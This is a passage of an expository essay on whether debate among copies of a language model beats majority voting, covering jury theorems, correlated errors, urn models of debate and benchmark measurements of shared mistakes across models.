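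Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with a more realistic condition, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". They allow p to fall below 1/2 on some questions, as long as questions with p a given amount below 1/2 are no more common than questions with p the same amount above it. For example, questions with p = 0.4 must be no more common than questions with p = 0.6. Larger groups are then more accurate, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions with p above 1/2, plus half the share with p exactly 1/2.

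When there are more than two possible answers, a large vote can pick the right one even if each copy is right less than half the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that a very large vote succeeds if the right answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, and fails if some wrong answer is more probable. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and scatters the rest over dozens of different mistakes will do very well in a large vote, but if a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the vote will pick that mistake.

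### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 easy ones, each copy has a 0.9 chance of being right. On 25 hard ones the chance is 0.4, and on 15 blind spots it is 0.02. For simplicity, suppose also that all copies that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. The table shows the average number of questions answered correctly. In the last column, three copies discuss each question, and a copy with the right answer always persuades the other two.

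| Questions | One copy | Vote of three | Very large vote | Three copies, a right one always persuades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy (p = 0.9) | 54.0 | 58.3 | 60 | 59.9 |
| 25 hard (p = 0.4) | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 15 blind spots (p = 0.02) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| All 100 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 60 | 80.4 |

Voting helps on the easy questions and hurts on the others, so the best group size depends on the mixture. Here five copies score 67.4, slightly better than three, but 21 copies score 64.4, about the same as one copy, and a very large vote is worse than not voting. This happens because the example has 25 questions with p = 0.4 and none with p = 0.6 to balance them, which violates Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition. Real systems can behave the same way. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reports that accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of votes increased, because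 additional votes helped on easy queries and hurt on difficult ones.

The last column, where truth always wins, beats the vote of three by 13.3 questions, and 10.8 of those come from the 25 hard questions. Three copies give differing first answers 72% of the time on a hard question, but only about 6% of the time on a blind spot. Adding copies would help only slowly on blind spots, because it takes 35 to make it more likely than not that at least one answers a given blind spot correctly, and that copy would then have to persuade the other 34.

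### The effective number of voters

The correlation r measures how far the copies' successes and failures coincide. It is 0 if they are independent, and 1 if the copies are always right together or wrong together. In the example, two copies given the same question, chosen at random from the 100, are both right 52.6% of the time. If they were independent, both would be right 0.643² = 41.3% of the time, and if they always succeeded together, 64.3% of the time. Since 52.6% is 49% of the way from 41.3% to 64.3%, r is about 0.49.

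Correlation makes the outcome of a vote less dependable. With n independent voters who are each right with average probability p, the share of right votes has a variance of p(1−p)/n. With correlated voters, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, one has to multiply this by 1 + (n−1)r. The share therefore varies as much as it would with a smaller number of independent voters, namely

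n / (1 + (n−1)r).

This is the effective number of voters. In the example, three copies count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 1.5 voters. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of these copies will count as much more than two voters. Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective number. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, gives the example of r = 0.3, where eight attempts count as 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that at r = 0.1 a committee of a thousand counts as about ten independent members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same ceiling to panels of language models that grade other models' work.

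The formula does not measure how accurate the vote will be. For example, suppose two models are both right 80% of the time.

- The first always gets half of the questions right, and has p = 0.6 on the other half.
- The second has p = 0.9 on 80% of the questions and p = 0.4 on the remaining 20%.

In both cases r is exactly 0.25, so neither group can count as more than four independent voters. Yet a very large vote among copies of the first model is right on every question, because p never falls below 1/2, while one among copies of the second is right on only 80% of questions. The accuracy of a very large vote depends on the share of questions where p is below 1/2, which can't be determined from r alone.

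Some models of correlated voting do imply that any positive correlation leaves even a huge committee with some errors. Both *Odds Law* and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) use a model in which a hidden variable with a bell-shaped distribution makes each case easier or harder for everyone. A bell curve has long tails, so there are always some cases on which p is below 1/2. The bell-shaped distribution may well be the more realistic assumption. The second paper fitted such a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and the fitted model predicted the loss from a committee's errors on cases left out of the fitting.

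The formula needs even more care after a discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that three copies count as little more than one voter after a long debate. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they are right, but whether the loss of independence did harm depends on which answers spread. Any discussion that always ends in agreement has r = 1 and one effective voter. This includes the discussion in the last column of the table, where the copies get 80.4 questions right and lost their independence because the right answers spread.

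### A model in which discussion changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proposes a mathematical model of debate in which right answers spread no better than wrong ones. The model is a version of Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory.

In a simple model of discussion, each of five copies has an urn with two white balls for the right answer and three black balls for a wrong one. Each copy answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so its chance of being right is 0.4. Every copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each one. If two answers were right, every urn now holds four white and six black balls, and the chance is still 0.4. If three were right, the chance rises to 0.5, and if only one was right, it falls to 0.3. On average two of the five answers are right, so the average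 chance after discussion is still 0.4.

The general proof is hardly longer. Suppose that an urn holds A balls, of which a share p are white, and that the copy reads m answers, each right with probability p. It can expect to add mp white balls, so the expected new share is

(pA + mp) / (A + m) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale: whatever its value now, the expected value after the next step is the same. A single debate may still end far from where it began. But over many debates on the same question, the average copy is right as often at the end as at the start. (In the formal version, a copy draws a set of probabilities centred on the proportions in its urn and then draws an answer from those, which doesn't affect the result.)

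This result depends on two assumptions. One is that the copies a given copy reads assign the right answer, on average, the same probability as it does. This holds if all copies start out the same and read one another, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail if, for example, three copies are arranged in a line and each reads only its neighbours. It also holds for a copy that reads only its own earlier answers, so revising alone doesn't help in this model either.

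The more important assumption is that a copy adds one ball for every answer it reads, whether the answer is right or wrong and whatever reasoning accompanies it. The expected number of right answers, mp, therefore enters the equation without extra weight.

The theorem is about the average copy, and discussion can leave that copy's accuracy unchanged while removing the benefit of voting. Suppose that three copies talk until they agree, and that the chance they settle on an answer equals the share of copies that first gave it. If one copy starts out right, the group ends up right a third of the time, and if two do, two thirds of the time. In the worked example, this group gets 64.3 questions right, the same as a single copy, whereas a vote before the discussion would have got 67.1.

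Choi and colleagues also conclude that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate. They prove that a vote by many copies is very likely to be right, assuming the copies find the right answer most probable. This assumption is reasonable for many questions, but it excludes shared blind spots, so the theorem gives no reason to trust a vote where they occur.

### How well the experiments fit

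Choi and colleagues tested these ideas in debates among five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1-8B. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and judgements about which of two texts is more helpful and harmless. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers when every copy reads every other copy's answers.

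| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

On average, voting beat debate with both models, and further rounds of debate made the results worse. Choi and colleagues found little difference between voting and the better forms of debate with a larger Qwen model and GPT-4, which they tested on fewer question sets. They also found a likely reason why some earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. When Choi's team extracted the copies' final answers the way an earlier group had, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75% to 67%, but that method missed many right answers. When they told the copies to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting beat debate by 94% to 89%.

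The results differed by subject, however. With Qwen, nearly all of the vote's advantage over debate came from arithmetic and school mathematics. In the other five subjects, two rounds of debate matched the vote or beat it by up to three points. Debate's largest loss was on 100 plain sums, where single copies were right 81% of the time, the vote 99% and the two-round debate 76%. If copies argued as people do, the correct answer should have won these debates, since a sum is about as demonstrable as a problem can be. With Llama, debate on the sums beat a single copy but still lost to the vote.

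Choi and colleagues tested the martingale property by plotting the average copy's accuracy over five rounds, and they describe the curves as essentially flat. Most are, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic falls steadily from 49% to 40%. The curves also seem to begin only after the first exchange. On the sums, they start at 54%, far below the 81% accuracy of single copies, so the largest change may have happened before the first plotted point. Choi and colleagues also ran a closer check, rerunning the next round of a debate five times from the same point, and the results fit the theory better. On formal logic, the average accuracy after the rerun was within about two percentage points of the accuracy before it.

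Even a perfectly flat curve would be only weak evidence for the model. The theorem applies to each question separately, but the curves average over hundreds of questions, so gains on some could offset losses on others. The copies were also instructed to use each other's opinions "carefully as additional advice", and were not asked to look for mistakes in them. A copy that treats its peers as advisers will probably behave more like an urn than one that treats them as opponents.

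### What follows if right answers persuade better

According to the argumentative theory, people at least judge answers on their merits, rather than adding one ball for each answer as the copies are assumed to do. The Paris students who read printed arguments were certainly not counting answers, because good arguments persuaded almost half of those who had been wrong and bad arguments persuaded none of those who had been right.

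We can build such a difference into the urn by adding two white balls for each right answer and still only one black ball for each wrong one. Five copies that start with a 0.40 chance of being right then have an average chance of about 0.49 after one round. With the same advantage and urns of the same size, five copies facing a blind spot, who start with a 0.02 chance, still average below 0.03 after one round. In nine groups out of ten, all five first answers are wrong, so every urn gains five black balls and the chance of a right answer drops to 0.01. Better judgement therefore helps much more on hard questions than on blind spots, where it has very little effect.

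In the worked example, three copies split with one right and two wrong on about 13 questions in 100, and with two right and one wrong on about 22. Discussion until everyone agrees corrects some of the 13 that a majority vote gets wrong, but it also introduces errors on some of the 22 that the vote gets right. It therefore beats the vote only if a lone right copy persuades the other two more than 1.6 times as often as a lone wrong copy does. The Paris students would have easily exceeded this ratio. The required ratio is higher when easy questions make up more of the total, because lone dissenters are then more often wrong.

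Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version of this asymmetry. Their program had the right answers, and once a copy gave the right one, the program stopped that copy from changing it. After five rounds, the Qwen groups averaged 83%, compared with about 71% in the ordinary debate and 77% for the vote. They present this as an upper bound on what a bias towards correct answers could achieve. But it probably overstates the effect of persuasion, because each wrong copy gets several more attempts and the program keeps any correct answer, even a lucky one. On a question with only two possible answers, guessing alone would do well under that rule.

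The experiments also included two methods that don't require knowing the correct answer. In one, a copy that agrees with the majority keeps its answer. In the other, each copy adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the debates' accuracy to about 75 or 76% after five rounds, but neither matched majority voting.

### When numbers outweigh reasons

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) allows messages to differ in strength and still reaches pessimistic conclusions about large groups of copies. In their model, a copy reads the question and the messages, infers the idea behind them, and writes an answer based on that idea. In the bat-and-ball problem, one idea might be "subtract a dollar" and another "set up an equation". Each message multiplies the odds of one idea against another by a factor that depends on how strongly the message favors the first.

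Suppose that a copy initially finds the wrong idea four times as likely as the right one, and that each message triples the odds of the idea it supports. After two wrong messages and one right one, the odds are 4 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3, or 12 to 1 in favour of the wrong idea. A better argument could in principle reverse this, but the strength it needs grows exponentially with the size of the majority. A single right message has to multiply the odds by 9 to cancel out two such wrong messages, and by 81 to cancel out four.

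Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of copies of one model grows, the chance that another round of debate will change the idea they give the highest probability goes to zero. They also prove that if enough messages express the same idea, those messages outweigh all the others and even the question itself, and that the more members of a group share a misconception, the lower the group's average accuracy at the end of the debate. They add that bringing in more models is unlikely to help, because different models learn from much the same data and tend to pick up the same misconceptions.

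The first two results hold in the limit of very large groups, but most debates involve three to six copies. The formula also multiplies the odds as if each message were a separate piece of evidence. When three copies make the same mistake because they share the same weights, the second and third messages add little to the first. A sensible reader who knew where the messages came from would discount the later ones, but the theorems describe readers who don't.

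Real models may well be such readers. Estornell and Liu showed models 11 earlier responses and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more responses gave it, the more likely the models were to repeat it. Estornell and Liu also ran ten-round debates among six copies of a model. On three of the four question sets, debate helped less when the first responses were more alike. Their measure of similarity didn't work well on the fourth set, arithmetic. Six copies of GPT-3.5 gained 35 points over a single copy on arithmetic, but only 2 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. This would be expected if debate corrects scattered slips but not shared misconceptions. The other models don't show the contrast so clearly, and since Estornell and Liu did not compare debate with a vote, some or all of the gain on arithmetic may have come from combining six answers.

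They propose three remedies: pass on only the responses that differ most from each other, pass on those most relevant to the question, and have a model list the misconceptions in each response and rewrite it. With all three together, GPT-3.5 scored 69% on TruthfulQA, compared with 63% for ordinary debate. But selecting for variety can only amplify dissent that already exists. Asking a model to list misconceptions may work better if it can detect errors that it would make itself, like the participants who rejected their own arguments when these seemed to come from a stranger. But a model is less likely to list a misconception that it shares.

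### What separates the hopeful models from the pessimistic ones

In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well* (2019), Ulrike Hahn, Momme von Sydow and Christoph Merdes simulated populations of voters, building on Condorcet's theorem. They showed that changes in who communicates with whom can make a majority more likely to be wrong, even when individuals are about as competent as before, because the voters become more alike and their errors no longer cancel out. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also uses spin models from physics, in which each particle tends to line up with its neighbours, to describe how small biases in single language models can become large ones in the group.

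Discussion can make a group more accurate even when it makes the members' judgments less independent. Mercier and Claidière cite an experiment in which 5,180 people estimated various quantities, talked for one minute in groups of five, and then revised their estimates. Both the individual estimates and the crowd's combined answer improved.

Bias can also help groups learn. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), the philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor modelled networks of people who gather and share evidence but tend to disregard evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Moderately biased groups often learned better than unbiased ones, because some members held on to an unpopular option long enough for the group to find out whether it was good. Stronger bias made groups worse. This supports Mercier and Sperber's idea that myside bias can be useful in groups,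 but stubbornness is not enough by itself. It helps Gabriel and O'Connor's groups because new evidence keeps coming in and favours the truth. In Choi and colleagues' urn, a stubborn copy is one that starts with more balls, and its expected accuracy still doesn't change.

These models differ mainly in whether they assume that being correct helps an answer spread. In the pessimistic models, an answer spreads because many members hold it or already lean towards it. In the hopeful ones, being correct also helps, either because listeners can recognise a better argument or because the world supplies evidence for the answer. Neither kind of model can establish whether correctness helps answers spread among language models, since each assumes a position on this from the start.

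*Supplement to Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) gives an invented example that optimistically assumes deliberation raises the share of questions with p above 1/2 from 30% to 70%. A very large group's majority vote would then be right 70% of the time instead of 30%. In the worked example, a discussion that raised p from 0.4 to 0.6 on the 25 hard questions would increase the number of right answers from a very large vote from 60 to 85. For the vote to get the blind-spot questions right too, discussion would have to raise p on them from 0.02 to above 0.5.

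The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how deliberation might bring about such changes among people: members share their sources, so each can judge from what all of them know. The more their sources differ, the more they have to share. Copies with the same prompt can exchange only reasoning. That may be enough for a problem in mathematics or logic, because the answer follows from the question and one copy only has to find the proof and show it to the others. If the question depends on a fact that the model learned wrongly, no amount of sampling is likely to produce an argument that corrects it.

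## Measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes

How much copies of a model can gain from discussion depends on what share of its errors are blind spots rather than slips that another copy would avoid. Researchers can measure this without holding debates by putting the same questions to one model many times, or to many models, and comparing the wrong answers.

### One model, many samples

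Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked nine models from the Qwen and Llama families trivia and science questions with free-form answers. Each model answered by always picking the most probable token. When that answer was wrong, they drew 15 random samples and checked whether all of them meant the same thing. As the models grew from a few billion weights to about 70 billion, errors that varied from sample to sample became far less common, while errors that recurred in every sample stayed about as common or became slightly more so. These recurring errors, or blind spots, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

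*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts and asked a model each question 50 times. Some of them tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of these sets of 50 answers, at least 80% of the answers were the same, and in 48% of those sets the shared answer was wrong. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried the question got at least 80% agreement on a wrong answer, whatever their prompt.

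Newer models make fewer errors, but resampling still corrects few of them. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered 77 questions five times each. Across the four models, ten first answers were wrong. Taking a vote over each model's five answers corrected only two of them, both from Claude Opus 4.

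Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can run with or without such reasoning on the same weights. Each model answered every question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question are the same. Each cell of the table gives the figure for the model with 8 billion weights, then the figure for the one with 32 billion.

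| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics, free answers) | 14%, 10% | 26%, 19% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics, free answers) | 38%, 30% | 51%, 49% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, up to ten options) | 60%, 59% | 75%, 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 65%, 61% | 77%, 74% |

Two copies that each picked a wrong option at random would pick the same one 33% of the time with four options and 11% with ten. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore leaves fewer questions for a debate to correct, but on those questions its copies are more likely to start from the same wrong answer.

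On very hard questions, majority voting lowers accuracy, as probability theory predicts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on the GPQA questions hardest for GPT-4.1 mini, single samples were right about 5% of the time. The majority vote was 5 percentage points less accurate, so it was almost never right.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes a score for the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples. According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), the score roughly equals the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. If eight of nine samples are right, the score is 1, the maximum, even though the model hardly varies. If eight give the same wrong answer and the ninth is right, the score is about 0.13. The score therefore describes the kind of errors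 a model makes, but not how often its copies would disagree.

### Why a higher temperature does little

An obvious way to get more disagreement is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 2 replaces the odds between two tokens with their square root.

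Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model is 999 times as likely to produce the wrong token as the right one. At temperature 2, the wrong token is still about 32 times as likely, so the right one appears in about 3% of samples instead of 0.1%. No temperature makes the right token more likely than the wrong one, so a vote over many samples will still pick the wrong one. This doesn't strictly hold when the model reasons before answering, because many different chains of tokens can lead to the same answer. But a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely at every step.

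Ding's data come from samples at temperature 1, so the blind spots persisted even when answers were drawn from the model's full probability distribution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that changing the temperature, other sampling settings and the prompt did not eliminate the sameness of a single model's outputs.

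### Different models, same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on Helm, where it would give 33%. One Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

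Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Looking only at shared errors avoids counting this agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

Suppose that two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, so their results would match on 82. If they are instead both right on 87 and both wrong on 7, their results match on 94, which is 12 more than expected. The largest possible excess is 18. Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues build on, divides the actual excess by the largest possible one, which gives 12/18, or 0.67. (When two models are equally accurate, this equals the correlation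 r between their errors.) Correcting for chance matters because matching on 82 questions would give an error consistency of 0 for these models but 0.63 for two models with 60% accuracy.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, does not. If the questions have four options and the models chose the same wrong option on 5 of the 7 questions they both missed, they gave the same answer to 92 questions. The number expected by chance is 81 plus a third of 1, or 81.3, so the score is 10.7/18.7, or 0.57. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its first choice.

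### Capability, developer and architecture

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same. They estimate that on Helm, two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 60% for an average pair. Sharing a developer adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer adds about 7 points, sharing an architecture 8, and high accuracy 5.

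Goel and colleagues doubt that question difficulty explains much of the trend. Strong models might make similar mistakes because they get only hard questions wrong, and hard questions may have especially plausible wrong options. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

Measurements from 2026 also suggest that choosing models from different developers does little to ensure different errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mixture of easier questions, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a similar result for models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models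 from different developers and at 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones (models whose developers publish the weights) was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were also less accurate.

### Open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. At temperature 2, with a sampling method that filters out very improbable tokens, 61% of the pairs of responses from the same model still scored above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto,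 word for word, for a social media page about success.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, a more hopeful result than the one Kim and colleagues cite.

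In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests with the same models' mistakes on ten sets of questions with known answers. Pairs of models whose responses were most similar in meaning shared wrong answers no more often than the least similar pairs. But pairs whose responses had more patterns in common in the order of characters, measured by how much one text helps a compression program shorten another, did share more errors. Models that give similar responses may therefore have produced them in different ways.

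### What can inflate or hide the overlap

Samples from a model can agree on a multiple-choice answer for reasons unrelated to the answer's content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orders in only 35% of cases, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained.

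Multiple-choice options can also hide blind spots, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it. Chen gave models the same GPQA questions with and without options. With options, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions. Without them, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model tested got wrong. A panel of five language models graded the free responses, so some of these failures may be grading errors, but the format clearly affects how often all the models fail the same question.

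Faulty answer keys are harder to distinguish from blind spots, because models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 questions wrong. On one of these, all four chose D, while the key gives B. Without an expert to check the question, we can't tell whether the models or the key is wrong. Some shared errors look like a common bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared mistakes came from the models' tendency to see contradictions too readily.

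Tieman and Markou tried to correct for wrong answers that attract models in general. They compared each pair's shared errors with how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer to the same question. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar character patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. These numbers are small, but they only measure whether two models are more alike than most. The correction removes mistakes that nearly all models make, and a debate can fail just as badly on those.

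Correlations between numerical errors can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But a forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence from rough numerical estimates that 15 small models made without answer options. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, and their average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 or more after removing the trend with the size of the true answer. Errors were not distinguishably more similar between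 models from the same family.

None of these measures captures the reasoning that led to an answer. Two copies could both answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, one because it subtracted a dollar and the other because it misread the question. This would count as a shared error, but if the copies read each other's reasoning, one might detect the other's mistake and then its own.

### How much a change of model buys

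Chen's study directly compares copies of one model with different models. Samples from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy averaged 0.42. By the formula for the effective number of voters, three copies count as about 1.2 voters and three of the different models as about 1.6. Combining three answers from different models beat combining three from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. That advantage depends on the models being about equally good. Across every possible group of three from the 15 models, a simple majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 points on the harder questions.

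The benefit may be larger for blind spots in particular. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error in every sample and found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made that error on only 9.6% of them. This is compatible with the much higher figures from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. For example, if the second model is wrong on a quarter of the first one's blind spots and gives the same wrong answer on 40% of those, the overlap is 10%. The Llama model was five times as large, so it may have known more of the answers.

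Chen gave 330 free-response competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only about 2%, so measuring models two at a time can understate how often a whole group fails together. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong answer keys. On the others, a debate among all 67 models would have started with no correct answer, so it could have succeeded only if the models reached one during the debate.

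## Debates among copies compared with voting and solitary revision

Much of the optimism about debate among copies goes back to an experiment with an early version of ChatGPT. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of having three copies debate each question. It compares them with the results from a single answer, from one copy that criticised and revised its own answer and, on some tasks, from a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions of each kind. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

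| | Single answer | One copy revising alone | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67 | 72 | 69 | 82 |
| School mathematics | 77 | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| MMLU | 64 | 58 | not tested | 71 |

Debate also gave the best results when the copies wrote biographies of computer scientists or chose chess moves. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers, which fits Mercier and Sperber's idea that some myside bias is useful in a group.

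Du and colleagues also describe debates in which every participant was wrong at first but the group still found the right answer. In one, ChatGPT and a different model, Google's Bard, debated a problem about Carla, who is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. ChatGPT counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart and answered 120 minutes. Bard confused percentages with gigabytes and answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the right answer, 160. The first answers were wrong in different ways, so each model had a reason to check again. Du and colleagues do not say how often this happened. They also report that debates sometimes ended in confident agreement on a wrong answer, and that when all the copies stated the same fact from the start, it was very hard to persuade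 one of them to change it.

With only 100 questions, debate's 4-point lead over voting in school mathematics could easily be due to chance. Its 13-point lead in arithmetic probably isn't, although Choi and colleagues later found that voting beat debate on plain sums with newer models. Du and colleagues left voting out of the MMLU comparison because they thought individual responses were hard to compare, but MMLU answers are single letters, which are easy to count.

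### What a debate has to beat

If three copies each answer a question and then revise twice, they produce nine answers. Comparing the result with a single answer credits debate with any improvement that comes from producing more answers. A vote among separate answers already removes many random errors, and a copy that looks at a problem again may notice its own mistake without help. A study needs three controls to find out whether the exchange itself is useful.

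An equal-compute vote uses as much compute as the debate to generate independent answers, then takes the most common one. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the vote seems to have counted three answers, while the debate generated at least six. In a reflection control, each copy revises its answer alone for as many rounds as the debate lasts, and then the copies vote. Du and colleagues had only one copy revise alone, so no vote could correct its mistakes. A third control shows each copy irrelevant messages, such as reasoning about another question. A longer prompt can confuse a model whatever it contains, so this control separates the effect of prompt length from the effect of the peers' arguments.

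Three studies from 2026 supply these controls between them, though none has all three for its group results.

### Nine votes against three debaters

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each question, revised their answers twice, and then settled the final answer by vote. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows average accuracy across the 23 models.

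| | Single answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

The vote of nine did as well as debate on three of the tasks and better on common sense, the only task where the difference was statistically significant. Without this comparison, the first two columns would suggest that debate works. The debating copies wrote about as much text as the nine voters, but they had to reread each other's answers in every round, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

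Ferreira and colleagues also repeated the biography task. In place of a vote, they pooled the claims from nine independently written biographies and had other models check them against reference articles. Of the claims that could be checked, 64.6% were right, compared with 55.6% after debate and 54.6% in single biographies. Pooling claims isn't quite the same as choosing one biography, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret, but debate clearly added little to a single biography here.

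Debate beat single answers by 4 points on average. That is close to the net effect of the copies' revisions, which changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Voting produced the same improvement without any need for persuasion.

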